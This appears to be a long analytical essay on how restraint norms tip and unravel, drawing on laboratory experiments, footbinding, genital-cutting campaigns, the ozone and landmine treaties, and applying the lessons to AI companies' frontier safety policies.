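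*Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (2024) distinguishes anticonformists, who oppose whatever the current norm is, from nonconformists, who ignore social pressure and choose the option they consider best. A population needs only about half as many anticonformists as nonconformists to get similar benefits. Anticonformists can also help a group return to the old behavior if it becomes the better one again. This is a drawback for a norm that is meant to last, because the people most willing to start it may also be the first to turn against it.

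Paying people to go first had mixed results. The reward condition gave a bonus to the four members who had kept longest to the color that most of the group chose at the end. All six groups had instigators, but only three passed the tipping point. In the other three, members earned an average of 15.7 points a round, compared with 19.9 in the baseline groups, where almost nobody had tried to switch. The bonus motivated the four most willing members but not the fifth, sixth and seventh, whose switch would have brought the group to the tipping point. The wide-gap list of eight companies has the same weakness.

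Polls and public information about preferences worked better, although neither changed the payoffs. The working paper reports nine successes in twelve groups for the two together, and the VoxEU article reports ten. Members already knew the odds of a preference change, so they gained only modest extra information. But the poll showed everyone how many wanted green, and everyone knew that the others had learned it too, which is close to what Chwe's model requires for people to act together.

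In most conditions, members learned the group's totals one round late. When they saw the totals immediately, one group changed quickly, but members of the other groups made fewer attempts to change the norm than in the baseline. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the instigators found out sooner that nobody was following them. A poll helped by showing that people wanted change, but a running count showed that few had acted on it. An industry tracker that lists which companies have signed a commitment resembles the running count.

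The ten-member groups are the closest to an industry with few firms. A higher penalty kept the cost of going first at 76 points. Three of the six groups changed, compared with none of the baseline groups. This is weak evidence, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The small groups also had the lowest average earnings of any condition, because their transitions took longer. Each member had more influence, which may have encouraged people to keep trying without making the group quick to follow.

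### Giving to a common pot

In the two-color game, as in the naming experiment, the costs end once everybody has switched. Restraint in a social dilemma remains costly even then, and the closest experiments on such continuing costs use public goods games.

In the standard public goods game, each of four people has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gets back 1.6 and the giver loses 0.6. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each person earns the most by giving nothing. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked participants how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever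 the others did. Most of the rest gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then gave less. In a later experiment with more participants, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders.

Contributions usually start fairly high and fall from round to round, even though many people are willing to follow others. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that this happens because most conditional cooperators match the others only partly. Suppose that in a group of ten, three people never give anything and the other seven each give 90% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it drops to 6.3, then 4.0, then 2.5. Without the three free riders it would fall more slowly, but it would still be down to 3.5 after ten rounds.

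In terms of Granovetter's diagram, this group's curve lies below the diagonal everywhere except at zero, so there is no tipping point. A committed minority can still raise contributions. If two of the seven matchers always give all 20 tokens instead, the average settles at about 7.3, but it falls towards zero again if they stop. Most participants are therefore willing to follow an example but not to continue once it ends. An observer who saw contributions rise after the two began could easily mistake this for a cascade.

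### How fairness can create a tipping point

Some conditional cooperators do have a tipping point. Berger and colleagues explain it with a theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. In the overfishing table without any penalty, a skipper who holds back while the other does too gets 3, and one who fishes hard against a restrained boat gets 4 while the other gets 0. Suppose that each point of difference, in either direction, bothers her as much as losing half a point. Fishing hard against a restrained boat is then worth only 4 − 2 = 2 to her, so she would rather hold back too. Being the only one to hold back is worth −2 to her instead of 0.

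She therefore prefers restraint if she expects more than 75% of the boats to show it. If being behind did not bother her, the threshold would be 50%. If each point she was ahead bothered her only as much as losing a fifth of a point, she would fish hard no matter what the others did. Guilt about being ahead creates the tipping point, and resentment of being behind raises it. Guilt is a less promising basis for a norm among companies than among people, because investors rarely mind being ahead, though some employees may feel uneasy about profiting from a rival's caution.

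People have different thresholds, and Berger and colleagues expect these to depend on how demanding the behavior is. For switching off the lights in a public bathroom, most thresholds would be low. In their illustration, the tipping point for this behavior is 10%, and everyone joins once a group passes it. For avoiding flights, they put the tipping point at 90%, which is hard to reach and would bring in only the last tenth of the population. If still more people refuse to cooperate under any circumstances, the tipping point disappears. These distributions are invented, but reviews of environmental campaigns do find larger effects on easy behaviors than on demanding ones. Berger and colleagues caution that researchers have also used different methods to study the two, which could explain part of the gap.

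The same reasoning explains why telling people what others do can backfire. Accurate figures discourage people who cooperate because they overestimate how many others do, and encourage people who hold back because they underestimate it. In a field study by Berger, at a cafeteria where many customers already used reusable mugs, telling customers the share of coffee sold in them increased mug use compared with a control group. At another cafeteria, where few customers used mugs, the same kind of information reduced mug use. *Social norm change* (2024), an overview of recent research, also reports that norm-based interventions sometimes backfire.

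A shared danger can strengthen a norm. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had participants spend 30 days playing a dilemma in which too little cooperation could cause a loss for the whole group. Higher risk led to stronger norms of cooperation, and behavior under the stronger norms changed more slowly when the risk changed. This is encouraging for restraint, provided people agree about the danger. The participants agreed because the researchers told them the risk, but AI companies have no equivalent source.

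### Persuading the people who were nearly persuaded

In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Efferson, Vogt and Fehr argue against starting a campaign with the people most willing to give up a harmful tradition, as campaigns often do. They use mathematical models and simulations, with female genital cutting as the motivating case, to study spillover, which is the change among people whom a campaign did not reach or did not convince directly.

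Suppose a community has 100 members. Thirty are willing to change once 10% of members have, and the other 70 are reluctant and wait for 40%. A campaign can persuade 30 people to change regardless of what others do. If it persuades the 30 willing members, the change stops there, because everyone else is waiting for 40 adopters. If it persuades 30 members at random, about nine will be willing and 21 reluctant. The other 21 willing members will then join, bringing the total to 51, which is enough for everyone else to change too.

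| Whom the campaign persuades | Willing people who follow | Reluctant people who follow | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 willing people | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 people at random | 21 | 49 | 100 |

As in the wide-gap list, an early promise from willing people adds little. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr conclude that a representative sample is the more reliable target. The table assumes that a campaign can persuade reluctant people as easily as willing ones. That is doubtful, and if it is wrong, some of the advantage is lost. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr also found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit spillovers even when everyone is inclined to conform. According to Berger and colleagues, these differences remained the main influence when the models included different social networks and campaign strategies.

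### Two party labels

A change can also fail because people have come to associate the old behavior with their group identity. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested this around the 2020 US presidential election with about 800 supporters of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Each group started with 12 people, who were all from the same party but were not told this. They met in random pairs over up to 45 rounds and earned money by choosing the same option as their partner. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a randomly chosen half of its members, who could now earn 350 points by choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. The rest still earned 200 points for matching and 50 for not matching.

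In one version, the options were the symbols @ and #, and groups moved quickly to the new option after the payoffs changed. The average spillover was 69% of the largest possible. In a group where the researchers had targeted half of the members, that means about 85% chose the new option (50 + 0.69 × 50 = 84.5). The other version was identical except that the options were pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden, faster than the groups with neutral symbols had settled on either option. After the payoffs changed, the average spillover was slightly below zero and not statistically different from it. Some members switched and others did not, so they kept failing to match and losing money until the end.

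The pictures had no effect on anyone's payoff, and nobody would have ended up with less money under the new option, but some of the targeted members still turned down the extra points. People who felt more strongly about the two parties or the two candidates were less likely to switch, which suggests that loyalties from outside the experiment were the main cause of these refusals. There was weaker evidence that groups that agreed quickly on their first norm were more resistant to a second one, whatever the labels. The election result made no clear difference on average.

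Rivals might likewise refuse a safety practice, even one that would cost them little to adopt, if the industry comes to see it as one company's trademark, or as one country's or party's cause. The targeted members who refused to switch gave up about 150 points or more a round, but they were individuals playing an online game, so it is hard to say how much money a company would give up for the same reason.

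Ehret and colleagues suggest that anyone trying to change a norm tied to identity should first weaken that tie and then promote the new behavior. They cite an advertisement from the Covid-19 pandemic in which CNN showed a face mask, told viewers that it was not a political statement, and then asked them to wear one. They know of no evidence on whether it worked, and note that conservative Republicans, the people it most needed to reach, have little trust in CNN.

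## Footbinding, the ozone treaty and the landmine ban

Some restraint norms have spread through a whole country or most of the world, including the end of footbinding in China, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines. For each, this section covers who acted first, what made it easier for others to follow, whether there was a visible threshold, and what would have happened anyway. The last is the least certain, because historians have no comparable case without the campaign or treaty.

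### Families who promised two things

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years. When a girl was about six to eight, her family folded her four smaller toes under the foot and bandaged it tightly to mold it to a length of about four inches. The process hurt for years and killed perhaps one girl in ten. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains that even parents who opposed the custom followed it because other families expected a bride to have bound feet, so sparing a daughter put her marriage at risk. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847.

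Missionaries acted first, founding an anti-footbinding society for their converts in 1874. They borrowed the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started a national society in Shanghai in 1895, aimed at the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society set up its headquarters there in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members.

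Families could accept the promise not to bind their daughters' feet because they also promised that their sons would marry only women with natural feet. If 50 families each have a son and a daughter and make only the first promise, the 50 girls must look for husbands among families that want bound brides. If they make both, the 50 sons must marry women with natural feet. Each new family then adds a possible husband for the other members' daughters and leaves one fewer for girls whose parents still bind their feet.

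Mackie uses Schelling's curves to explain how such an association could tip a whole marriage market. The numbers below are invented to fit his diagram. Let *x* be the share of families that have stopped binding. The benefit of binding increases slightly as *x* rises, because bound feet are a mark of rank and are more distinctive when fewer women have them.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
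|---|---|---|
| Payoff from binding | 2*x* | 2*x* − 1 |
| Payoff from natural feet | 10*x* − 4 | 10*x* − 3 |
| Smallest group that does as well as if everyone still bound | 40% | 20% |
| Tipping point | 50% | 25% |

Before the campaign, 40% of families can form an association without being worse off, but they are too few to tip the market. The members therefore have a reason to recruit and to publicize the harm of binding. If they persuade people to value bound feet a little less and natural feet a little more, the tipping point drops to 25%. The association is already larger than that, so the remaining families follow.

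On the curves, the temptation to break the pledge lasts until the association reaches 50%, although Mackie writes that it disappears at the first of the sizes above. At 40%, a family with natural feet gets 0 and a family that goes back to binding gets 0.8. Until 50%, something else has to hold the members. Mackie mentions the damage to a family's honor if it broke a public pledge. The promise about sons would also help, since a family that went back could no longer marry its daughter to a member's son. In the earlier formula this is part of the penalty *s*.

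The best evidence for tipping is how quickly footbinding ended. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of females had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. These figures are presumably for successive age groups of girls, since older women's feet could not recover. But nobody recorded what share of families in any marriage market had pledged when the rest gave up binding. The 300,000 members were less than a tenth of one percent of China's population, far below any national tipping point. They could still have been a large share of the families in particular towns.

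A fast ending can also have other causes. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered any direct propaganda against footbinding. She argued that the custom declined because cheap factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replied that her data complement his account, and that the associations and the elite could have influenced rural people indirectly. He also argued against a broader explanation, the general modernization of the family, because parents still arranged 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, long after city families had begun to give up binding. That is a good objection to the broader explanation, but it doesn't answer Gates's argument about work.

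The new Nationalist government banned footbinding in 1912, and this time the ban succeeded in many places. The associations may already have changed what people expected of one another, or the new government may have been better at enforcing its laws. The associations probably mattered most in the cities, where the change began before the ban, and may have mattered much less in the countryside.

### Does the same method end genital cutting?

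Mackie thought the method could also work in Africa against female genital cutting, the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. He cited a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60% of the women wanted to abolish cutting, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. He proposed associations of parents who would make the same two promises as the Chinese families. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had invented a similar pledge without knowing of his article. Development agencies spent millions of dollars a year on programs built on this idea. The programs often led up to a festival where families publicly declared that they had stopped cutting.

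Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory behind these programs in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a study published in *Science* in 2015 under another title. They started with a simple model in which a marriage is worth *b*, cutting a daughter costs *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families have the same custom. Cutting then spreads if more than (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*) of families do it and dies out if fewer do. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the threshold is 70%. The model predicts that once a community has settled, either every family cuts or none does.

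The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer honestly when officials ask about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna on the girls' feet. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her childhood, and traces stay on the toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during a routine medical exam whether she had been "purified", the local term for being cut.

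One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between a high group and a low group. A model in which every community was different fitted the data overwhelmingly better than one with two types of community. The researchers also checked whether each community might contain separate marriage pools, one that cut and one that did not. If so, a test of unconscious attitudes with 2,260 adults should have found one cluster of people favoring cut girls and another favoring uncut girls, but it found only one cluster. Cutting and non-cutting families apparently often lived next door to each other.

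Some of the communities could have been partway through abandoning cutting when the researchers visited. But if cutting ended as fast as footbinding did in Tinghsien, 44 of 45 communities would be unlikely to be partway through at the same time.

A better defense of tipping is that families have different thresholds. A community can then settle at an intermediate level, as in Granovetter's model. In *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) point out that Efferson and colleagues rejected only the idea of a single threshold for everyone, not the idea that families influence one another. Novak (2017) argued in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, using data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso, that such differences make it uncertain whether a tipping point exists. Her later work found signs of a tipping point in some communities but not in others.

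This makes the festivals' effect uncertain. Vogt said in a University of Zurich statement that a declaration might have little or no effect beyond families already inclined to stop. A campaign that recruits only willing people has the same problem. Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the Sudanese study had not tested any interventions, so it could not show which ones work.

A later experiment did test declarations, in 141 Somali communities with more than 8,000 participants (La Ferrara 2025, *Changing Harmful Norms*). People at a community meeting voted anonymously on whether to abandon infibulation and guessed how many others would vote to abandon it. Some meetings ended there. In others, the organizers announced the result, asked everyone who favored abandonment to step into a circle on the ground, or did both. Most Somali girls undergo a milder form of cutting, so infibulation was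 already uncommon.

| What followed the vote | Daughters neither cut nor due to be | Infibulated, in optimistic meetings | Infibulated, in pessimistic meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Announcement | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Public declaration | 4.3% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.2% | 3.3% | 4.1% |

Announcing the vote nearly doubled the share of daughters who were uncut and had no cutting planned, while declarations alone had no clear effect on that share. Declarations seemed to reduce infibulation in optimistic meetings (those whose average guess was at or above the median), where more people stepped into the circle. In pessimistic meetings fewer people did, and infibulation was no lower than in meetings where nothing followed the vote. Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues report that correcting people's beliefs reduced infibulation by 39% two years later.

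People therefore learn from a public declaration that some of their neighbors want change, but also how few are willing to say so. Andreoni and colleagues' laboratory groups had a similar problem. A poll helped them, but a running count of who had switched did not. The Chinese associations Mackie studied may have avoided this problem by recruiting quietly until they were large enough to matter.

The same research team studied whether the milder form of cutting could be a step towards no cutting. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intermediate practice leads on to the better one only under certain conditions. One is that the social penalty for changing in a single jump exceeds the combined penalties for the two smaller steps. If a family would lose 10 points of social standing by making the jump and 3 by taking each step, the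 middle option can help. If they would lose 6 at each step, people are likely to take the first and stay there. The Somali data suggested the second pattern. Families moved from infibulation to the milder form in the 1990s, and in the model they stay with it without some outside push. In a simulation, however, moving 10% of people from the milder form to no cutting was enough to start a general move in that direction.

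### A treaty that closed its market to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and some related chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each country could hope to benefit from the others' cuts while its own factories took over their customers. This gain is the prize *g* from the earlier formula.

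The United States was among the first to act, banning most CFC spray cans in 1978, and it later pushed for a treaty. The 1987 text required producing countries to cut their output in stages to half its 1986 level (FCDO, 1990). Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had an extra ten years.

Two rules made it easier for countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Under Article 16, the treaty would not take effect until at least 11 parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, so no country had to cut back alone or in a small group. Article 4, titled "Control of trade with non-Parties" in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on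 importing products that contained them were to follow.

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions like these turn a dilemma into a game with a tipping point, and that a minimum membership rule helps countries get past it. Suppose, for example, that cutting back leaves a country 1 worse off, and that trade in the chemicals and the goods that use them is worth 3 to a country that can trade with the whole world. Members and outsiders cannot trade with each other.

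| Members' share of the world market | Payoff inside | Payoff outside |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

While membership is small, joining leaves a country worse off because it gives up most of its market. Above two-thirds, members do better than non-members, and the gap widens with every new member. The tipping point matches the treaty's entry rule only because I chose numbers that produce it, and the real one would have differed from country to country. But the example shows why the trade ban and the entry rule belong together. A trade ban among a few countries would mainly have hurt those countries, and the entry rule meant that they did not have to start one until membership was large. The entry rule made each ratification a conditional pledge, and AI developers could make similar pledges.

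The entry rule also set a public threshold. It required a share of world consumption as well as a number of countries, so small states that used few of the chemicals could not have met it on their own, however many joined. Any country or bloc with more than a third of world consumption could have blocked the treaty by staying out. Enough countries ratified for the treaty to take effect on the first possible date, January 1, 1989.

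The United States had reason to make the cuts even without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. These figures depend heavily on how one values deaths decades in the future, but the benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost. For the United States, then, *b* was larger than *c* whatever other countries did, unlike for a company that gives up a profit in the hope that its rivals will follow.

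In 1997, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their emissions by more than the treaty yet required, in a pattern consistent with each pursuing its own interest. They suggested that the treaty may have been largely symbolic. This explanation fits the early cuts by rich countries better than the treaty's later spread to poor ones. China and India stayed out at first, despite the threat to their trade. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The trade ban therefore never had to bring in the most reluctant large countries by itself. It took a combination of self-interest, the trade ban and the fund to bring in every UN member by 2009.

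### A treaty that most mine owners did not join

The landmine treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which go on killing civilians long after a war ends. A country that gives up this cheap weapon could be at a disadvantage against a neighbor that keeps it, and the treaty has no rule penalizing that neighbor.

The first movers were charities and activists, who formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and a group of mostly middle-sized states. Belgium passed a national ban in 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a treaty that did not yet exist. More than 120 did.

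The landmine ban is one of the main examples in the best-known theory of how norms spread among states, set out in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). The paper divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, activists called norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to take up an idea. A tipping point separates this stage from the second, the norm cascade, in which other governments adopt the norm, largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. In the third, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

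Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them, though they offered this tentatively and said there was no convincing theory of why norms tip at all. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported the mine ban, and the number doubled in the next seven months. The timing also has a simpler explanation. Axworthy had announced the date of the signing ceremony more than a year in advance, so a government with no strong objection could wait until the deadline and then sign, whatever the count was in May. The date may have led governments to act at about the same time, as rain leads people to open their umbrellas in Weber's example.

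They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if its absence would compromise the norm's purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in this sense. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

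By the first definition, the treaty is missing many of its most critical states. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and states outside the treaty hold most of the world's remaining mines. Finnemore and Sikkink say that not every critical state has to adopt the norm, but they don't say how many are enough, which makes the idea hard to test. It is even harder to apply to AI, where a third of five frontier developers would be two companies, and any of the other three could keep racing.

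Petrova, a political scientist, argues from the landmine treaty and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions that norms can take off even because of great-power opposition, if campaigners and leading states work to engineer a cascade. One plausible reason is that the negotiators did not have to weaken the text to win the great powers' support. In September 1997 the landmine negotiators refused the exceptions that the United States wanted, including one for Korea, and the United States stayed out. A stricter treaty that fewer of the important states sign could be better or worse than a looser one that they all sign.

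For most signatories, *c* was small, because they had few mines and no plan to use them. Joining became easier mainly because refusing became more embarrassing. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole that helps explain when embarrassment works. People gain honor by doing a good thing that few others do, and suffer stigma by failing to do a good thing that most others do. As a behavior spreads, the honor shrinks while the stigma grows, so the total pressure to join may rise or fall. Canada earned a lot of honor in 1997, while the 150th member earned hardly any. The stigma of refusing was weaker than the number of members suggests, because three of the most powerful countries in the world also refused.

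The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect, which it did in March 1999. Unlike the ozone treaty's two-thirds rule, this threshold did not ensure that a member's likely enemies would also be bound.

That gap became important after Russia, which had never joined, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines there on a large scale. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's government announced similar plans two weeks later. A withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which could not legally complete a withdrawal during a war, said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

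All five countries that left had become full members in 2003 or later, several years after the treaty took effect. This roughly fits a threshold model, in which the last to join a cascade should be the first to leave it. But these countries both joined late and left early because they are close to Russia. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so it left at a considerable loss. The departures may also have influenced one another, since four governments that announce their plans together share the criticism and make it easier for a fifth to follow.

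Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the negotiations in 1997, and its government argued in 2025 that weakening the norm would make mines easier to use elsewhere. Its long public commitment to the norm may partly explain why it responded differently to the same threat. About 160 states are still members, but most face no comparable threat, so their membership is weak evidence of how strongly the norm constrains them.

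### What outsiders had to lose

| Norm | Cost of staying outside | Condition for starting | What else could explain the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feet | Members' sons would not marry the family's daughters | Enough pledged families in one marriage market | Factory textiles and the 1912 ban |
| Ozone treaty | No trade in the chemicals with members | 11 ratifications with two-thirds of consumption | The United States gained by acting alone, and a fund paid poor countries |
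| Landmine treaty | Criticism | Any 40 ratifications | Most signatories gave up little, and the date was fixed |

The norm against footbinding and the ozone treaty both included a rule that penalized outsiders, and the penalty grew as more joined. The landmine treaty relied mainly on stigma. The first two have lasted better. Chinese families did not go back to footbinding, and no country has left the ozone treaty, while five have left the landmine treaty.

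The penalties may not explain all of this, because restraint also became easier in some cases and harder in others. Once people stopped expecting brides to have bound feet, a family gained little or nothing by binding its daughters' feet. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, so countries soon gave up very little by not using them. Mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbors after 2022. The ozone treaty might have lost members too if the substitutes had failed, and a trade penalty for leaving the landmine treaty might not have stopped a government that feared an invasion.

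The landmine case seems the closest match for AI developers so far. A company that refuses to make a safety commitment can expect criticism and perhaps some trouble with recruiting, but the companies that do make one can't shut it out of a market. Governments and large customers could, for instance by buying only from developers that admit outside evaluators. Holding back may also become a greater disadvantage, as it did for Poland and Finland, if models become more profitable or a rival gets ahead. Some developers have already loosened their own safety policies.

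## How adoption reverses, and what AI developers' safety policies show

The thresholds that make a norm spread can also produce a downward cascade, in which some departures lead to others. If a company made a safety commitment because five others had, it has a reason to drop the commitment when one of the five does, and its departure may give another company a reason to leave.

### How a norm comes apart

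Suppose the eight companies with thresholds from 0 to 7 have all adopted a commitment, and the company with threshold 4 then leaves for a reason of its own, such as a change of owner. Each of the other seven now has only six fellow adopters, so the company with threshold 7 leaves because it needs seven. The companies with thresholds 6 and 5 then leave in turn. The remaining four have three fellow adopters each, which is enough for all of them, so the cascade stops.

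In this list, the number of adopters that remain always equals the threshold of the company that left. If the company with threshold 7 leaves, no others follow. The company with threshold 0 would have adopted whatever the others did, but if it leaves, all the others leave too. Reluctant companies are the most useful to an organizer who is building up adoption, but losing the willing ones is the main risk when trying to preserve it.

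Real companies would probably not leave so quickly. A company that has hired evaluators and written procedures doesn't get the money back by abandoning them, and breaking a public promise may embarrass it more than never having made one. Suppose each company will therefore stay with up to two fewer fellow adopters than it needed to join.

| Companies that leave for their own reasons | Adopters left if leaving costs nothing | Adopters left if companies tolerate two fewer |
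|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Thresholds 0 and 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Thresholds 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two departures now affect no one else. After the third, five companies remain, so each has four others. The company with threshold 7 needs five others to stay, so it leaves, and the other four drop out one at a time.

If the company with threshold 2 came back, it would be the only adopter, because the next company will rejoin only after three others have. There were six adopters just before the threshold-2 company left. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. An established norm can survive at a level of adoption that would be too low to start it, but once it has collapsed, undoing the departure that preceded the collapse does not restore it.

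Hysteresis can also hide how weak a norm has become. In the harbor of 40 boats, the tipping point was 1/*k*, where *k* is the penalty for fishing hard against a restrained boat. Suppose every boat holds back while the penalty gradually falls because buyers stop caring.

| Penalty *k* | Tipping point | Boats holding back | Boats that can defect before the norm collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 40 | 29 |
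| 2 | 50% | 40 | 19 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 40 | 7 |
| 1.05 | 95% | 40 | 1 |

The number of restrained boats would not change until the last stage, when two skippers having a bad season could end the norm. Raising the penalty back to 2 would not restore the norm unless 21 boats held back first. The baseline groups in the two-color experiment were also slow to change, and kept a color that almost none of their members still wanted.

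For AI developers, the penalty for weakening a safety policy would shrink if job candidates, customers and journalists lost interest in safety, and the temptation would grow with the revenue from a new model. A company can also publish a new version of its policy that promises less, rather than withdraw it as five states withdrew from the landmine treaty. The number of companies with a policy then stays the same.

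### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it originated the idea of a frontier safety policy. Anthropic published the first one on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024. That month, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to identify dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model reached them. Four more companies signed later.

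In December 2025, METR counted published policies from twelve of the 20 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the other eight as having published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

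There is some direct evidence that these companies influenced one another. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that two of its new kinds of report parallel Anthropic's revised policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This shows that OpenAI borrowed parts of its rivals' policies, but it might have had a policy without them. OpenAI's first framework is the most likely to have been a response to Anthropic, since it appeared three months after Anthropic's policy and five months before the Seoul summit. But METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry, and OpenAI may have started writing before Anthropic published. The companies that followed after May 2024 had also made a promise to two governments, which makes them more like Weber's people who open their umbrellas because it is raining.

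METR found that all twelve policies described safeguards for released models, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. This fits the earlier ranking of commitments by how demanding they are, since the most demanding one is the least common.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve policies and found that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. If the race to the top that Amodei describes were strong, companies should have copied the best parts of one another's policies, and the median should have been much closer to 54%. Companies seem to have mostly copied the practice of having a policy, though two years may be too short for the best parts to spread, and some of the graders' criteria may not matter much for safety.

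In China, the norm spread without its most restrictive part. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They promised to test models for severe threats, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety bodies. They also made promises about data security and open-source models. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at Seoul, so 16 of the 17 were new to such promises.

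Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired them. But the Seoul commitments center on red lines, meaning capabilities that should trigger action, and the Chinese commitments do not. He suggests that the government may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to reassure its technology companies after an earlier crackdown. Without red lines, a company that promises to look for danger has not promised to hold anything back if it finds it. The Chinese commitments have official backing, because the research institute that announced them belongs to the industry ministry. Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance laid the foundation for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

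### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that promise. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations by itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the recommendations now include a level of security meant to keep out very well-resourced attackers.

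Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

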